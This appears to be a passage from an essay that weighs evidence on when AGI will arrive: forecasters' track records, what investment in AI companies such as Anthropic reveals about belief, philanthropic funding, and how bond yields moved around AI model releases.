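The XPT's organisers hoped to find that people who forecast well over two years also had distinctive views about the longer term, because others could then give those views more weight. They compared participants' accuracy on the 38 resolved questions with their estimates of various catastrophic risks by 2100. All the correlations were close to zero, and none was statistically significant. The most accurate quarter of participants did not differ consistently from the least accurate quarter in their views on long-term risk.

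This is weaker evidence than it may seem. With 169 people, a correlation has to be about 0.15 before it stands out from chance. Accuracy on 38 questions is also a noisy measure of skill, and noise makes correlations look smaller:

$$r_{\text{observed}}=r_{\text{true}}\times\sqrt{\text{reliability}}$$

If a quarter of the variation in scores in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament reflected lasting differences in skill and the rest was luck, a true correlation of 0.3 between skill and long-run forecasts would show up as only 0.15. The one-quarter figure is a guess, but a modest link could easily have gone unnoticed. The long-run questions were also about risks, and someone can expect AGI in 2030 but think it will be harmless.

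In the AI Digest survey, people who expected HLMI by 2030 tended to forecast higher benchmark scores than those who expected it later, but the two groups were about equally accurate. The people with longer timelines did very slightly better, but the difference wasn't significant. A good record on next year's benchmarks therefore gives little reason to prefer either group's date for AGI. Nearly all the respondents expected HLMI by 2040, so the comparison doesn't show how accurate someone with a median of 2070 would have been.

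Alexander (2026) raises the same problem for AI forecasters in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*. They now equal or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary questions, but nobody knows how quickly their accuracy drops on other kinds of questions.

One XPT question will soon give a little evidence about whether superforecasters or domain experts forecast AI more accurately. Participants estimated the chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. Superforecasters said 1% and domain experts said 9%. The result will favour the experts by 9 to 1 if he does, and the superforecasters by only about 1.09 to 1 if he doesn't.

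### Picking winners afterwards

People who predicted a period of fast AI progress are not necessarily more reliable about what comes next. Todd says that the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt was one of the few people to predict AI's success in mathematics, in July 2025. The AI critic Gary Marcus had called Schmidt's forecast "pure fantasy". Schmidt deserves credit, but if thousands of public figures make bold predictions, some of them will be right even if none has special insight.

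The AI Digest survey had enough participants that some could have done very well by luck. There were 421 of them and ten scored results, counting the three risk ratings that resolved. If all 421 had flipped a coin to guess whether each result would fall above or below some threshold, we would expect four or five of them to get at least nine right, and there would be about a one in three chance that somebody got all ten. Their forecasts for the following year would still be no better than chance.

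Luck can explain twenty correct forecasts more easily than twenty correct guesses about coin flips, because a single belief, such as that the faster trend since 2024 will continue, can determine a forecaster's answers to all twenty questions. If the trend continues, she gets all twenty right, although she was right about only one thing. If progress is slow that year, she gets nearly all of them wrong, and someone who expected slower progress gains the reputation for accuracy instead.

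A single ranking also exaggerates how much forecasters differ in skill. If a quarter of the variation in scores reflects lasting skill, as in the example above, a forecaster who finishes two standard deviations above average should finish only about half a standard deviation above average next time.

Ajeya Cotra came third out of 421 in the AI Digest survey. Many people already relied on her timelines in 2022, so her rank is better evidence of skill than it would be for an unknown forecaster singled out only after the results. The evidence would be stronger still if Epoch AI had listed all the well-known entrants in advance. Its account names only two, who came third and 14th, so readers don't learn about any who finished in the middle.

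It is a mistake to judge forecasters by successes or failures picked out afterwards. People can dismiss AGI by quoting the failed predictions of Simon, Minsky and Musk, or promote it by quoting the superforecasters' failed 2.3% forecast. AI Digest has repeated its survey for 2026, so anyone who thinks the leading forecasters of 2025 have real skill can write down their names now and check how they rank when the results are in.

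## What investment in AI companies reveals about belief

Many people give more weight to what investors do than to predictions, because investors lose money if they back the wrong company, while forecasters who name the wrong year lose some reputation at most. Before committing a large sum, investors can also question staff, inspect the accounts and sometimes try unreleased models. Company heads may gain from exaggerating, but they have to convince people who stand to lose money if the claims are wrong. It should be hard to raise tens of billions of dollars for something hopeless, especially under scrutiny from the world's press.

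Venture capitalists lose less from bad investments than it seems, because they mostly invest other people's money. They typically collect about 2% of the fund each year whatever happens and keep about a fifth of any profit. Investors also don't always use their access to private information. Theranos raised more than $700 million for blood tests that didn't work, from wealthy backers who had done little checking. Some AI researchers who deal with investors say most investors don't understand the technology and will fund almost any project with qualified people behind it.

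Theranos could hide its failure because outsiders couldn't test its blood-testing machines, whereas anyone can try a language model. So investors in AI companies can hardly be mistaken about whether the current products work, but they could badly misjudge what the next ones will do.

### How little belief an investment implies

Even a careful investor may think AGI is very unlikely. Suppose a stake in an AI company will be worth H times its cost if AGI arrives soon and L times its cost if it doesn't. With a probability p of AGI, the stake breaks even on average when:

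$$pH+(1-p)L=1,\qquad\text{so}\qquad p=\frac{1-L}{H-L}$$

Suppose a stake in an AI company returns 50 times its cost if AGI arrives soon and half its cost if it doesn't. The investor breaks even on average if the probability of AGI arriving soon is 0.5/49.5, or about 1%, so someone who is 99% sure that it won't could sensibly buy the stake. If the stake returns 1.5 times its cost without AGI, the investor needn't believe in AGI at all.

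Most investors want to do better than break even, because they could have put the money elsewhere. The last column of the table gives the probability they need if another investment would have doubled their money over the same period.

| Return with AGI | Return without AGI | Probability needed to break even | Probability needed to match doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 times | 0.5 times | 1.0% | 3.0% |
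| 50 times | nothing | 2.0% | 4.0% |
| 50 times | 1.5 times | none | 1.0% |
| 10 times | 0.5 times | 5.3% | 16% |
| 5 times | 0.5 times | 11% | 33% |

An investor in a small company can make 50 times their money, but that is much harder to imagine for someone who bought Anthropic's shares when it went public in November 2026. The offer price valued the company at $1.5 trillion (Oreskovic, 2026, *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share*). Fifty times that is $75 trillion, more than half of what the whole world produces in a year. If these buyers could make at most five times their money with AGI and would lose half of it without AGI, they would need to give AGI at least an 11% chance to expect to break even.

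But these investors may not have been betting on AGI. If Anthropic's revenue tripled from September's $65 billion a year to roughly $200 billion and 30% of that were profit, the company would be worth $1.5 trillion at 25 times profit. That is an ambitious plan for a software company, but it doesn't require a machine that can do nearly all intellectual work.

How much an investment reveals about belief in AGI therefore depends on how well the investor expects the company to do without it. Suppose investors would fund a company with probability 0.8 if AGI were coming soon, and with probability 0.6 if it weren't, because the company could profit anyway. Their investment then has a likelihood ratio of 1.3 and should raise a listener's probability that AGI is coming soon from 10% to 13%. If the company were worthless without AGI, the second probability might be 0.2, and the listener's probability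 should rise to 31%.

Critics often say that OpenAI and its rivals must talk up AGI because they will go bankrupt without it. If that is right, and investors know it, then investors have bet large sums on AGI and must think it has a real chance. If the chance were 0.05%, a payoff of 50 times the investment would add only two and a half cents to the expected value of each dollar invested. A critic who thinks AGI is that unlikely has to say either that investors are fooling themselves or that they expect to profit without AGI. Both are possible, but the second fits the revenue figures better, and it undermines the claim that these companies depend on AGI.

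### How optimists set the price

A share price combines the decisions of many investors, but it can be far above what the average investor thinks the share is worth. The economist Edward Miller explained why in 1977. The people who buy a share are the ones who value it most. Those who think it overpriced can sell it short, which means borrowing shares, selling them and hoping to buy them back for less. If short selling is difficult or expensive, pessimists can only stay away, and the price depends on the optimists.

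Imagine a company whose shares will be worth $200 each if AGI arrives soon and $20 if it doesn't. A thousand investors give AGI probabilities spread evenly from 0% to 40%, and each can afford one share. Their average is 20%, which would make a share worth $56. If there are only 100 shares, however, the 100 most optimistic investors will buy them all. The least optimistic of these buyers gives AGI about a 36% chance, so the price is:

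$$20+180\times0.36\approx85$$

If the company issued another 100 shares, it would have to attract buyers who give AGI only a 32% chance, and the price would fall to about $78 without anyone changing their mind. The price also depends on how much people disagree. If the thousand estimates ran only from 15% to 25%, the average would still be 20%, but the price with 100 shares would be about $63. People disagree about AGI far more than about most things that affect share prices, so the distortion could be large.

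In March 2000, the technology company 3Com sold about 5% of its subsidiary Palm, a maker of handheld computers, to the public and planned to give the rest to its own shareholders. Each 3Com share would bring its owner about one and a half Palm shares. Palm closed its first day at $95, so a 3Com share should have been worth at least $140, but it closed at $82. *Can the Market Add and Subtract?* (Lamont and Thaler, 2003) found that short sellers had great trouble borrowing Palm shares. Optimists had set Palm's price, and for months the people who saw the mistake couldn't correct it.

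It is even harder to bet against a company that isn't listed on a stock exchange. When a private company such as OpenAI raises money, its valuation comes from the investors who agreed to take part, and those who thought the price too high have no effect on it.

Some buyers have no opinion about AGI. They may follow other respected investors, which can start a cascade, or they may buy because they expect to resell at a higher price. Hedge funds bought technology stock to resell during the internet boom, though they didn't believe the prices were sensible. Markus Brunnermeier and Stefan Nagel (2004) found that the funds held a great deal of this stock as prices rose and often sold before the fall. Private investors put money into Anthropic in May 2026 at a valuation of $965 billion (Anthropic, 2026). By November they were perhaps 40% ahead on paper, after allowing for the $119.5 billion that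 the company had raised from new shareholders (Dina, 2026, *Anthropic shares fall over 10% as its total raise hits $119.5bn*). This gain didn't require AGI, because it came from other investors becoming keener.

### Railways and the internet

Investors can be right about a technology and still lose money. In the 1840s the British public rushed to buy railway shares, and in 1846 Parliament passed 272 acts for new lines. Between 1845 and 1850 railway shares lost more than half their value. Companies built only about two thirds of the lines Parliament approved. Yet passenger numbers kept rising through the crash, and railways transformed the country much as their promoters had predicted.

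The internet boom ended in a similar way. The Nasdaq Composite, an index with many technology companies, fell by 78% between March 2000 and October 2002 and took until 2015 to recover. Amazon lost more than 90% of its value before becoming one of the largest companies in the world. Cisco, which sold the equipment the internet ran on, was briefly the world's most valuable company in 2000, and its shares didn't pass that year's peak until December 2025.

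Share prices depend on which companies will profit, how soon, and how much competition will reduce their profits. The internet did not make internet companies rich as soon as their high share prices in 1999 implied, but it still became important after those prices had collapsed by 2002. AGI could likewise arrive early and still ruin most of its investors, for example if several companies reached it at about the same time and competed away the profits.

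These examples are somewhat unfair to AI investors, because people remember booms in technologies that succeeded. Investors have also spent heavily on ideas that failed. The booms show that a technology can be real even if heavy investment in it is followed by a crash, but they don't show how often technologies that attract heavy investment turn out to be real.

### AI shares in late 2026

Share prices for AI companies swung sharply in the autumn of 2026. On November 5 the Nasdaq Composite fell 5.5%. Reuters, in *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (2026), reported that investors were worried about how companies were financing AI, what the spending would earn, and whether the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections would slow data centre construction. None of these worries was that AI had stopped improving. *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*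 (Stan, 2026) noted that US indexes were at seven-month lows on November 19, when Anthropic's shares began trading.

Anthropic's own price moved even more. The figures below come from Stan, from MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026) and from 快科技's *Anthropic上演大反转* (2026), a Chinese news report on the recovery. The last column shows the chance of AGI soon that would justify each price, using the invented values from the example above ($200 with AGI and $20 without).

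| Date (2026) | Anthropic's share price | Chance of AGI soon, if nothing else mattered |
|---|---|---|
| November 18, offer price | $83 | 35% |
| November 19, opening | $111.50 | 51% |
| November 19, close | about $97 | 43% |
| November 20, close | $88.30 | 38% |
| November 25, low | $73.85 | 30% |
| December 3, close | $121.04 | 56% |

Few people can have lowered their estimate of the chance of AGI from 51% to 30% in one week and then nearly doubled it the next. Different values for the shares would give different percentages, but they would swing just as much.

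Other factors explain the swing better. Only about 8.4% of Anthropic was in the offering, so a fairly small group of buyers and sellers set the price for the whole company, as in Miller's argument. 快科技 attributes part of the swing to the small supply of tradable shares, and also mentions news that Anthropic was backing new American encryption standards. The German report *IPO-Absturz vergessen* (2026) expected the company's coming inclusion in the Nasdaq 100 to lift the shares further, because index funds have to buy the shares in their index. Amodei announced the training delay and the pause in releases in the middle of the recovery. This should have made investors expect less near-term revenue, but three days later the shares closed at a record.

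The supply of shares is about to grow. MarketWatch lists the dates on which agreements that stop staff and earlier investors from selling will expire. The expiries will release 303 million shares on December 15, the same number on January 5, and 353 million each on January 19 and February 2. Together with shares that insiders could already sell on the first day, this will raise the number available from 1.1 billion to about 2.75 billion. By Miller's argument, the price would fall even if nobody's beliefs changed, so a fall on those dates would not by itself show that investors had lost faith in AGI. The fall may be smaller than in the example, because traders know the dates in advance and some were already betting on a fall, as the headline *Anthropic short interest climbs as IPO lockup expiry nears* indicates.

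Staff at AI companies know what the unreleased models can do, but their share sales are limited evidence of when they expect AGI. An engineer with nearly all her savings in one company has good reason to sell some of her shares even if she is confident of AGI by 2028. It would be more informative if many staff kept all the shares they were free to sell.

AI shares don't always move together. *Anthropic Fizzles While the Market Sizzles* (Moadel, 2026) reports that on November 23, shares in AI infrastructure suppliers surged on the return of Nvidia's Jensen Huang, while Anthropic's fell. This would be strange if both mainly reflected beliefs about when AGI will arrive, because earlier AGI should be good for both.

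The way companies finance AI makes investment even harder to interpret. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published on November 26, calls this financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and warns that it makes stress in one area more likely to spread. Financing is circular when, for example, a chip maker invests $10 billion in an AI company that then spends the $10 billion on its chips. The same money appears once as investment and again as sales, though no outsider has contributed anything. If half the price of the chips is profit, the chip maker gets $5 billion back immediately. If its stake then loses half its value because AGI never arrives, the chip maker still breaks even, provided that the AI company wouldn't have bought the chips without the investment. Such an investment can therefore be worth making even for an investor who is certain AGI will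 never arrive.

Lending to AI companies is weak evidence that investors expect AGI. The largest cloud companies will issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds this year, more than twice as much as last year, according to Dow Jones' *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). Bondholders receive fixed payments and no share of the profits from AGI, so they only have to believe that the companies can repay them. These companies already made large profits before the boom began.

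A fall in prices would be evidence for later AGI dates if it happened because investors had learned that new models were disappointing. That doesn't seem to have been the reason this autumn. The Bank of England describes repeated swings in expected AI earnings since July, but also finds that frontier AI kept getting more capable over the same months.

A lasting crash could also delay AGI directly, because companies would struggle to raise the money to train larger models. Forecasters who expect AGI soon mostly assume that spending on computing power will keep growing. If investors stopped paying for it, those forecasters should move their dates later, whether or not the investors understood the technology. Suppose a severe crash in the next five years has a 30% chance of happening if AGI arrives within ten years and a 60% chance if it doesn't. After a crash, someone who had given AGI a 50%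 chance of arriving within those ten years should lower it to 33%, and someone who had given it 10% should lower it to about 5%. The first person would have good reason to reconsider, but the crash wouldn't show that the second had been foolish to take a 10% chance seriously.

### An investor's forecast of AGI in 2027

Some investors also make explicit forecasts, so we don't have to infer their beliefs from their investments. The most prominent recent one is Nathan Benaich's prediction of "AGI 2027". Lee reports that the only explanation offered for it is that AI is advancing very quickly.

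Benaich has been better than most investors at checking his own forecasts. The State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) lists 69 graded forecasts since 2018, of which 33 were right, 13 partly right and 23 wrong. The success rate is 48%, or 57% if each partly right forecast counts as half. The ten forecasts from 2025 did worse, with two right, five partly right and three wrong.

The forecasts came without probabilities and differed greatly in boldness, so their record doesn't imply that "AGI 2027" has about a 48% chance. One correct forecast, that Nvidia's challengers would fail to meaningfully weaken its position, was fairly safe. Another forecast, which proved wrong, was that a video game generated by AI in real time would be the year's most-watched title on the streaming site Twitch. That would have been remarkable, but AGI within about a year is a bolder forecast than any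 on the list.

The report has also graded its predictions generously at times. In 2023 it predicted that an AI-generated song would reach the top ten of the American singles chart or Spotify's list of the year's top hits. It later counted this prediction as correct, citing a song that had gone viral before the prediction and another that reached number 27 in Germany. A prediction about AGI that doesn't define the term leaves far more room for generous grading than one that names a chart.

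Benaich's other remarks suggest what he can't mean by AGI. In *The State of AI Report 2026*, Benaich (2026) writes that nobody has yet demonstrated sustained and fully autonomous self-improvement by AI. He also thinks robotics is only approaching its "GPT-2 moment", a reference to a 2019 language model that wrote fluent but often senseless text, so his AGI presumably doesn't have to do physical work. Lee suggests reading the prediction as a declaration to mark the report's coming tenth anniversary. On that reading, it expresses an investor's excitement and hardly counts as a forecast. Lee also allows that leaving out the definition may even be honest when nobody agrees on one.

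Benaich has invested in AI companies since 2013 and names several of them in the same post, including the self-driving company Wayve. *The Year AI Went Industrial*, a review of the previous year's edition, notes that he acknowledges conflicts of interest without specifying them. His investments don't reveal much about when he expects AGI either, since funds that back young companies usually wait many years for returns, and these companies could succeed whether or not AGI arrives in 2027.

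Investors can also pay more for AI companies while saying that AGI is further away. *AI in 2026*, by the venture firm Sequoia Capital, describes a "progressive walk-back" of the "AGI in 2027" forecast in Silicon Valley from June 2025 onwards. Yet Anthropic's valuation rose from about $62 billion in March 2025 to $183 billion in September. If investors were mainly paying for an early AGI, they should have paid less as the expected date moved later.

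### Philanthropic funders

Charitable foundations have also spent heavily on the assumption that AGI might come soon, mostly on research to make it safe. They don't expect a financial return, so a rising market can't explain their decisions. But grants, like investments, are only an indirect measure of belief, because they also depend on how much is at stake and how many others are already working on the problem.

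Suppose a $10 million grant would reduce the chance that AGI kills everyone by 0.001 percentage points, if AGI arrives within the period the funder cares about. With eight billion people alive, that is worth 80,000 lives on average. The same money might save 2,000 lives through a very good health charity, at $5,000 each. The grant is then the better choice if the probability of AGI is above:

$$\frac{2{,}000}{80{,}000}=2.5\%$$

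If hardly anyone else works on the problem, the first grants may do ten times as much good, and a probability of 0.25% would be enough to justify them. These figures are guesses, and the effect of such a grant is almost impossible to measure. But they show why someone who thinks AGI is unlikely could still spend large sums preparing for it.

The largest of these funders is Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. In 2016 its co-founder Holden Karnofsky wrote that transformative AI had at least a 10% chance of arriving within twenty years, and the organisation made the risks from it a priority on that basis. In 2021 he put the chance at more than 10% by 2036 and about 50% by 2060. Cotra's report had a median of about 2050, and in 2022 she moved her own median to about 2040. The organisation's leaders therefore began a large grant programme when they thought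 it quite likely that they were decades early. Anyone who inferred from the programme's size that they expected AGI soon would have overestimated their confidence.

People can also make the same payment for different reasons. In 2017 Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million, mainly to gain a say in how the company handled safety, and Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board. An investor who paid that much would have been betting that OpenAI would succeed.

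Funders' beliefs are rarely independent of the forecasts they might seem to confirm. When Open Philanthropy announced the OpenAI grant, it disclosed that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were also its technical advisers and shared a house with Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister. Its main donor, Dustin Moskovitz, later became an early investor in Anthropic. Open Philanthropy has also funded Epoch AI, the Forecasting Research Institute, 80,000 Hours and Redwood Research, so much of what outsiders read about AGI timelines comes from groups that share a funder.

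The funding doesn't seem to have determined the results. The Forecasting Research Institute's panels have given some of the latest dates of any group, and Redwood Research publicly doubted Anthropic's early date. The greater risk is counting one opinion twice. Open Philanthropy employed Cotra to estimate when transformative AI would arrive, then used her estimate in deciding what to fund. Someone who has already taken her forecast into account should change their own estimate very little on learning that Open Philanthropy spends money in line with it. They would learn more from a foundation outside this network that had looked into AGI sceptically and then decided to pay for preparations.

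## What interest rates reveal about belief

Transformative AI could make a thirty-year loan to the US government a bad idea, even for someone who has never thought of buying shares in an AI company. In thirty years the lender might be so rich that the repayment hardly matters, or might be dead. Investors who took either possibility seriously would want a higher return for lending. Some economists therefore look at government bond prices for signs that investors expect transformative AI.

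A bond pays fixed sums on fixed dates. Its yield is the yearly return to someone who buys it at today's price and keeps it until its final payment, so the yield falls when the price rises. Some governments also sell bonds whose payments rise with inflation. The yields on these bonds measure the real interest rate, which is the interest rate minus expected inflation, fairly directly.

### Why bonds may be a better test than shares

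AGI could arrive without making any particular AI company's shareholders rich. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, point out that a government might take over the company that built it, or the company might never have sold shares to the public. AI that killed everyone would also make all shares worthless, so share prices might hardly move if investors both hoped for rapid growth and feared extinction. However, both expectations should raise real interest rates, and a government bond pays the same amount whichever company builds AGI.

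### Why people would save less

People save mostly because they expect to need the money later. Someone who will be ten times richer in a few years gains little from an extra dollar then, so she has good reason to spend more now. Someone who expects to die soon has no use for savings either. If many people think like this, fewer of them lend and more want to borrow, so borrowers have to offer a higher real interest rate. A simple formula puts these reasons together:

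$$r=\delta+\gamma g+x$$

Here r is the real interest rate and δ is impatience, the extra return people want just for waiting. The growth rate of consumption is g, and γ measures how much people dislike having plenty in some years and little in others. The annual risk of extinction is x. A lender who expects a 5% chance each year that nobody will be alive to collect wants an interest rate about 5 percentage points higher. The table assumes δ is 1% and γ is 1.

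| What people expect | Growth | Annual extinction risk | Real interest rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary growth | 2% | 0% | 3% |
| Explosive growth from AI | 30% | 0% | 31% |
| Ordinary growth and some danger | 2% | 5% | 8% |

With a higher γ, faster growth can lower share prices. If γ is 2, growth of 2% gives a real rate of 5%. A share whose dividends grow with the economy is then worth 1/(0.05 − 0.02), or about 33, times its yearly dividend. Growth of 10% gives a real rate of 21%, and the share is worth about 9 times its dividend.

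There is some evidence for both parts of the theory. Using data from dozens of countries, Chow and colleagues found that real rates tended to rise by roughly half a percentage point for each point that forecasters added to their growth expectations. At that ratio, a jump from 2% growth to 30% would add about 15 points. But no country in the data came near such growth, and expected growth explained at most a tenth of the changes in rates. Evidence on the risk of death comes from Malawi, where people saved more and invested more in education after a new AIDS treatment raised their life expectancy.

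Growth might not always raise interest rates. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that "economic growth" can take different forms. If growth mainly brought new goods, for example, rich people might still have good uses for extra money. Chow and his colleagues accept that growth might not raise rates in that case, or if people cared only about how their spending compared with everyone else's. The danger of extinction would still raise rates in both cases.

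### The dilemma of 2023

The US 30-year real interest rate was about 1.6% when Chow, Halperin and Mazlish first published the argument, on the EA Forum in January 2023. They calculated what the rate should have been if investors had expected transformative AI. In their model, transformative AI brings an 85% chance of 30% annual growth and a 15% chance of human extinction.

| Chance of transformative AI | Increase in the 30-year real rate |
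|---|---|
| 10% by 2043 | 0.5 points |
| 20% by 2043 | 1.1 points |
| 45% by 2043 (close to Cotra's 2022 forecast) | about 3 points |
| 50% by 2032 | 6.5 points |
| 50% by 2027 | 13.0 points |

They concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely in the next 30 to 50 years, or the market was badly underestimating it and long-term bonds were far too expensive. They thought the market was probably right, though they described their argument as one model among several that people should consider.

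The argument works much better against very short timelines than against a moderate chance of transformative AI. Real rates in the data had never exceeded 5%, so it is hard to believe that investors gave transformative AI a 50% chance by 2027. But a 20% chance by 2043 would have added only 1.1 points, which would be very hard to detect given that the 30-year real rate had risen by two points during 2022 alone, probably because of inflation, war and central banks.

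A substantial chance of explosive growth raises long-term real interest rates surprisingly little. Suppose there is a 50% chance that growth will jump from 2% to 30% in ten years. If it does, people will be about 230 times as rich in thirty years as they are now, and the payment from a thirty-year bond will be worth almost nothing to them. Investors will therefore pay about half as much for the bond today. Halving the price adds only about 2.4 percentage points to the bond's yearly return, which takes the real rate from 3.0% to 5.4%. Chow and colleagues get a larger increase for a 50% chance by 2032 because they assume the same yearly chance continues afterward.

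### Where long-term rates stand now

Real rates have risen since then. In *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), a Mercatus Center interview recorded on March 31, 2026, Halperin put the US 30-year real rate at 2.75%. He said this was the highest in 20 or 25 years but not outside historical norms.

Rates then rose further. In August, Robertson (2026) reported in *AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk for markets* that inflation-adjusted borrowing costs across major economies had reached their highest level in more than a decade. Five days later, the ordinary 30-year Treasury yield, which includes expected inflation, was at its highest since 2007 (Richmond, 2026, *30-Year Treasury Yield Hits Highest Level Since 2007*). Inflation-adjusted yields seem to have risen again in November, when inflation-linked bonds around the world lost 1.91% of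 their value and ordinary government bonds lost only 0.43% (金融界, 2026, *AI抛售风暴之下，市场交易逻辑从抗通胀转向防经济放缓*).

The increase from 1.6% to 2.75% is about what the 2023 model gives for a 20% chance of transformative AI within twenty years. But other things also raise rates, so the increase doesn't show that investors believe in such a chance. Halperin thinks monetary policy and the fight against inflation probably explain most of the rise since the pandemic. In his view, markets still don't expect 30% growth within the next five or ten years, and maybe not within twenty.

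He also says that 5% growth would be hard to detect in interest rates. AGI could arrive without causing explosive growth. If slow regulators and a shortage of electricity limited its effect on the economy, it might raise growth only to 5%. Someone could therefore expect AGI in 2030 and still think that bonds are correctly priced.

### Falling yields around model releases

Many things affect the level of interest rates, so *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) looks at how bond yields changed when companies released new AI models. The July 2026 version covers 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. If investors learn something about AI's future on those dates, yields should move.

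Long-term yields fell, on average by more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities, and were still lower six weeks after the release. For a bond that makes a single payment in twenty years, a fall of 0.1 percentage points raises the price by about 2%. Much of the fall came in the two or three weeks before the release, perhaps because some outsiders had already tried the model.

Andrews and Farboodi then divided the releases by how Metaculus's median forecast for AGI moved around them. Yields fell clearly around the 17 releases where the forecast moved earlier, but the changes around the 13 where it moved later were small enough to be chance.

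They checked the results in three ways. First, they drew 5,000 sets of random dates, with the same number in each year as the real releases, and counted how often yields changed as much around those dates as around the real ones. Second, they kept the release dates but shifted the yield record by up to 199 trading days in either direction. Third, they checked whether yields fell most around the releases that brought the forecast date of AGI forward the most. The table gives the probability that chance alone would produce a result at least as strong, after allowing for the many bonds they examined.

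| Releases and test | 15 trading days before and after | 30 trading days before and after |
|---|---|---|
| All releases, random dates | 0.04 | 0.13 |
| All releases, shifted yields | 0.08 | 0.15 |
| AGI forecast moved earlier, random dates | 0.007 | 0.04 |
| AGI forecast moved earlier, shifted yields | 0.03 | 0.12 |
| Size of yield and forecast changes | 0.003 | 0.44 |

The evidence is fairly good for the shorter period and weak for the longer one. Sixteen of the 30 dates were in 2025, so many of the periods overlap and the study contains fewer than 30 separate episodes. Other news could also have moved yields. For example, two models came out on March 14, 2023, four days after Silicon Valley Bank collapsed. Leaving out any single date made little difference, but leaving out certain sets of two or three made the result statistically insignificant.

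Yields didn't rise around the releases when AGI forecasts moved later, which is puzzling. Andrews and Farboodi suggest that even these releases were mildly good news about AI. Metaculus's estimate of the chance of human-level AI before 2040 still rose by an average of 0.5 percentage points around them, compared with 1.3 points around other releases. But nearly all of these changes date from 2022 and 2023, because the estimate was above 95% from autumn 2023 onwards.

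### What the simple model makes of the fall

The formula for the real interest rate predicts the opposite of what happened. A new AI model presumably doesn't make people more patient, so real rates should fall only if investors expect slower growth or see less chance of an extreme outcome. In Andrews and Farboodi's version, that chance, x, covers both extinction and a world so rich that bond payments no longer matter. If γ is 2, the average release lowered expected annual growth by 0.049 points, the annual chance of an extreme outcome by 0.098 points, or both by smaller amounts.

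These figures add up to implausible totals. Over 30 releases, the annual chance of an extreme outcome would have fallen by 2.93 percentage points, unless other news raised it in between. Investors would have had to start from at least 2.93% a year when ChatGPT came out, or nearly a 60% chance over thirty years, which hardly any of them can have believed. If expected growth explained everything instead, expected growth would have fallen by 1.47 points, most of the 1.8% that Chow and colleagues assumed for an economy without transformative AI.

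A change in the chance of extinction or limitless wealth can't be the whole explanation. Either outcome would make ordinary and inflation-linked bonds equally worthless, so a change in its probability shouldn't affect their relative price. But ordinary long-term bonds became more expensive relative to inflation-linked ones around the releases.

Andrews and Farboodi consider the model's assumptions unrealistic and don't conclude that investors expect AI to slow growth. They conclude that investors may take transformative AI seriously, because news about AI moved the price of an asset that has no direct connection to AI companies. That inference is reasonable, but investors who expected AI to hold down wages a little, or to make tax revenue grow a little faster, might also buy more bonds. The study is better evidence that investors think AI matters for the whole economy than that they expect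 AGI by any particular date.

### Other explanations for falling yields

If AI's gains go mostly to people who own shares, yields could fall while the economy grows faster. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) presents a model in which growth rises from 2% to 11% and the safe interest rate still falls to near zero. The people who set the price of safe bonds may be workers who expect AI to reduce their wages. With δ at 1% and γ at 2, workers who expect their consumption to shrink by 0.5% a year would accept a real rate of 1% − 2 × 0.5%, or zero. Rich people also tend to save a larger share of what they have, so a boom that enriches them may lead them to buy more bonds.

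Chow and colleagues had anticipated part of this objection. They argued that rich people have most of the money and therefore the most influence on prices, and that growth of 30% would be impossible without benefits across the whole economy. These are good arguments if growth reaches 30%, but they are less convincing if AI raises growth to 5% and most of the gains go to a few companies.

Yields could also fall because people save more when they are worried. The bond manager PIMCO suggests that households may build up savings in case AI takes their jobs, even if AI eventually makes the economy grow faster. It found that a market measure of long-run real rates fell by a total of about one percentage point on 43 days since January 2023 when companies released major AI models, although the measure rose by about one point over the whole period. PIMCO sells bond funds, so it has an interest in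 giving people reasons to buy bonds.

Andrews and Farboodi found little sign that uncertainty explained the fall. If investors had become less sure about long-run growth, the most distant interest rates should have fallen most, because that uncertainty would build up over time. Instead, they fell about as much as less distant ones. But this test only concerns uncertainty about the growth of the whole economy, and a worker may fear losing her job even if she is certain the economy will grow.

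Yields may also have fallen because investors expected AI to speed up growth, which would raise tax revenue and make US government debt safer. Andrews and Farboodi doubt that this is the main reason, since the cost of insuring against a US default showed no strong pattern around the releases. PIMCO estimates that about half of the fall in long-term yields came from a lower term premium, the extra return investors want for locking up their money. A lower premium would be consistent with safer government debt, but it could also mean that worried people wanted more safe bonds.

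All these explanations weaken the 2023 dilemma. If good news about AI can lower interest rates, investors could expect a great deal from AI without causing the high rates that Chow and his colleagues looked for.

### Open and closed models

Nearly all the models in Andrews and Farboodi's study are closed, which means the company keeps the trained model to itself and customers pay to use it. Open-weight models can be downloaded, changed and run by anyone on their own computers. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren 2026) adds more open-weight models and compares 24 closed releases with 23 open ones.

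Yields on 30-year Treasury bonds fell by 0.13 to 0.18 percentage points around releases of closed AI models and rose by 0.11 to 0.15 percentage points around releases of open ones. Across all releases, the effect was close to zero. This resolves much of the puzzle about how the falls could add up to so much, but it is unclear why similar technology should move yields in opposite directions.

It might be because open models spread the gains from AI more widely. Many firms could then profit from AI and would borrow to invest in it, while closed models mostly enrich a few companies and their shareholders. This explanation would fit the idea that yields fall when investors expect the gains to go to the rich. Björkegren mentions several other possible explanations, including that the release dates coincided with unrelated market movements.

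His result needs confirming with new data. In some of his tests, the rise around open releases was hard to distinguish from the general trend, though the difference between open and closed releases held up better. He also divided the releases by quality, by country and by whether AGI forecasts had shifted to earlier dates, but none of these made a consistent difference. The last finding counts against Andrews and Farboodi's main result, which depends on that division. In Andrews and Farboodi's sample, adding the mostly open models of Meta and DeepSeek left the pattern similar but weakened the statistical evidence.

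### Borrowing to build data centres

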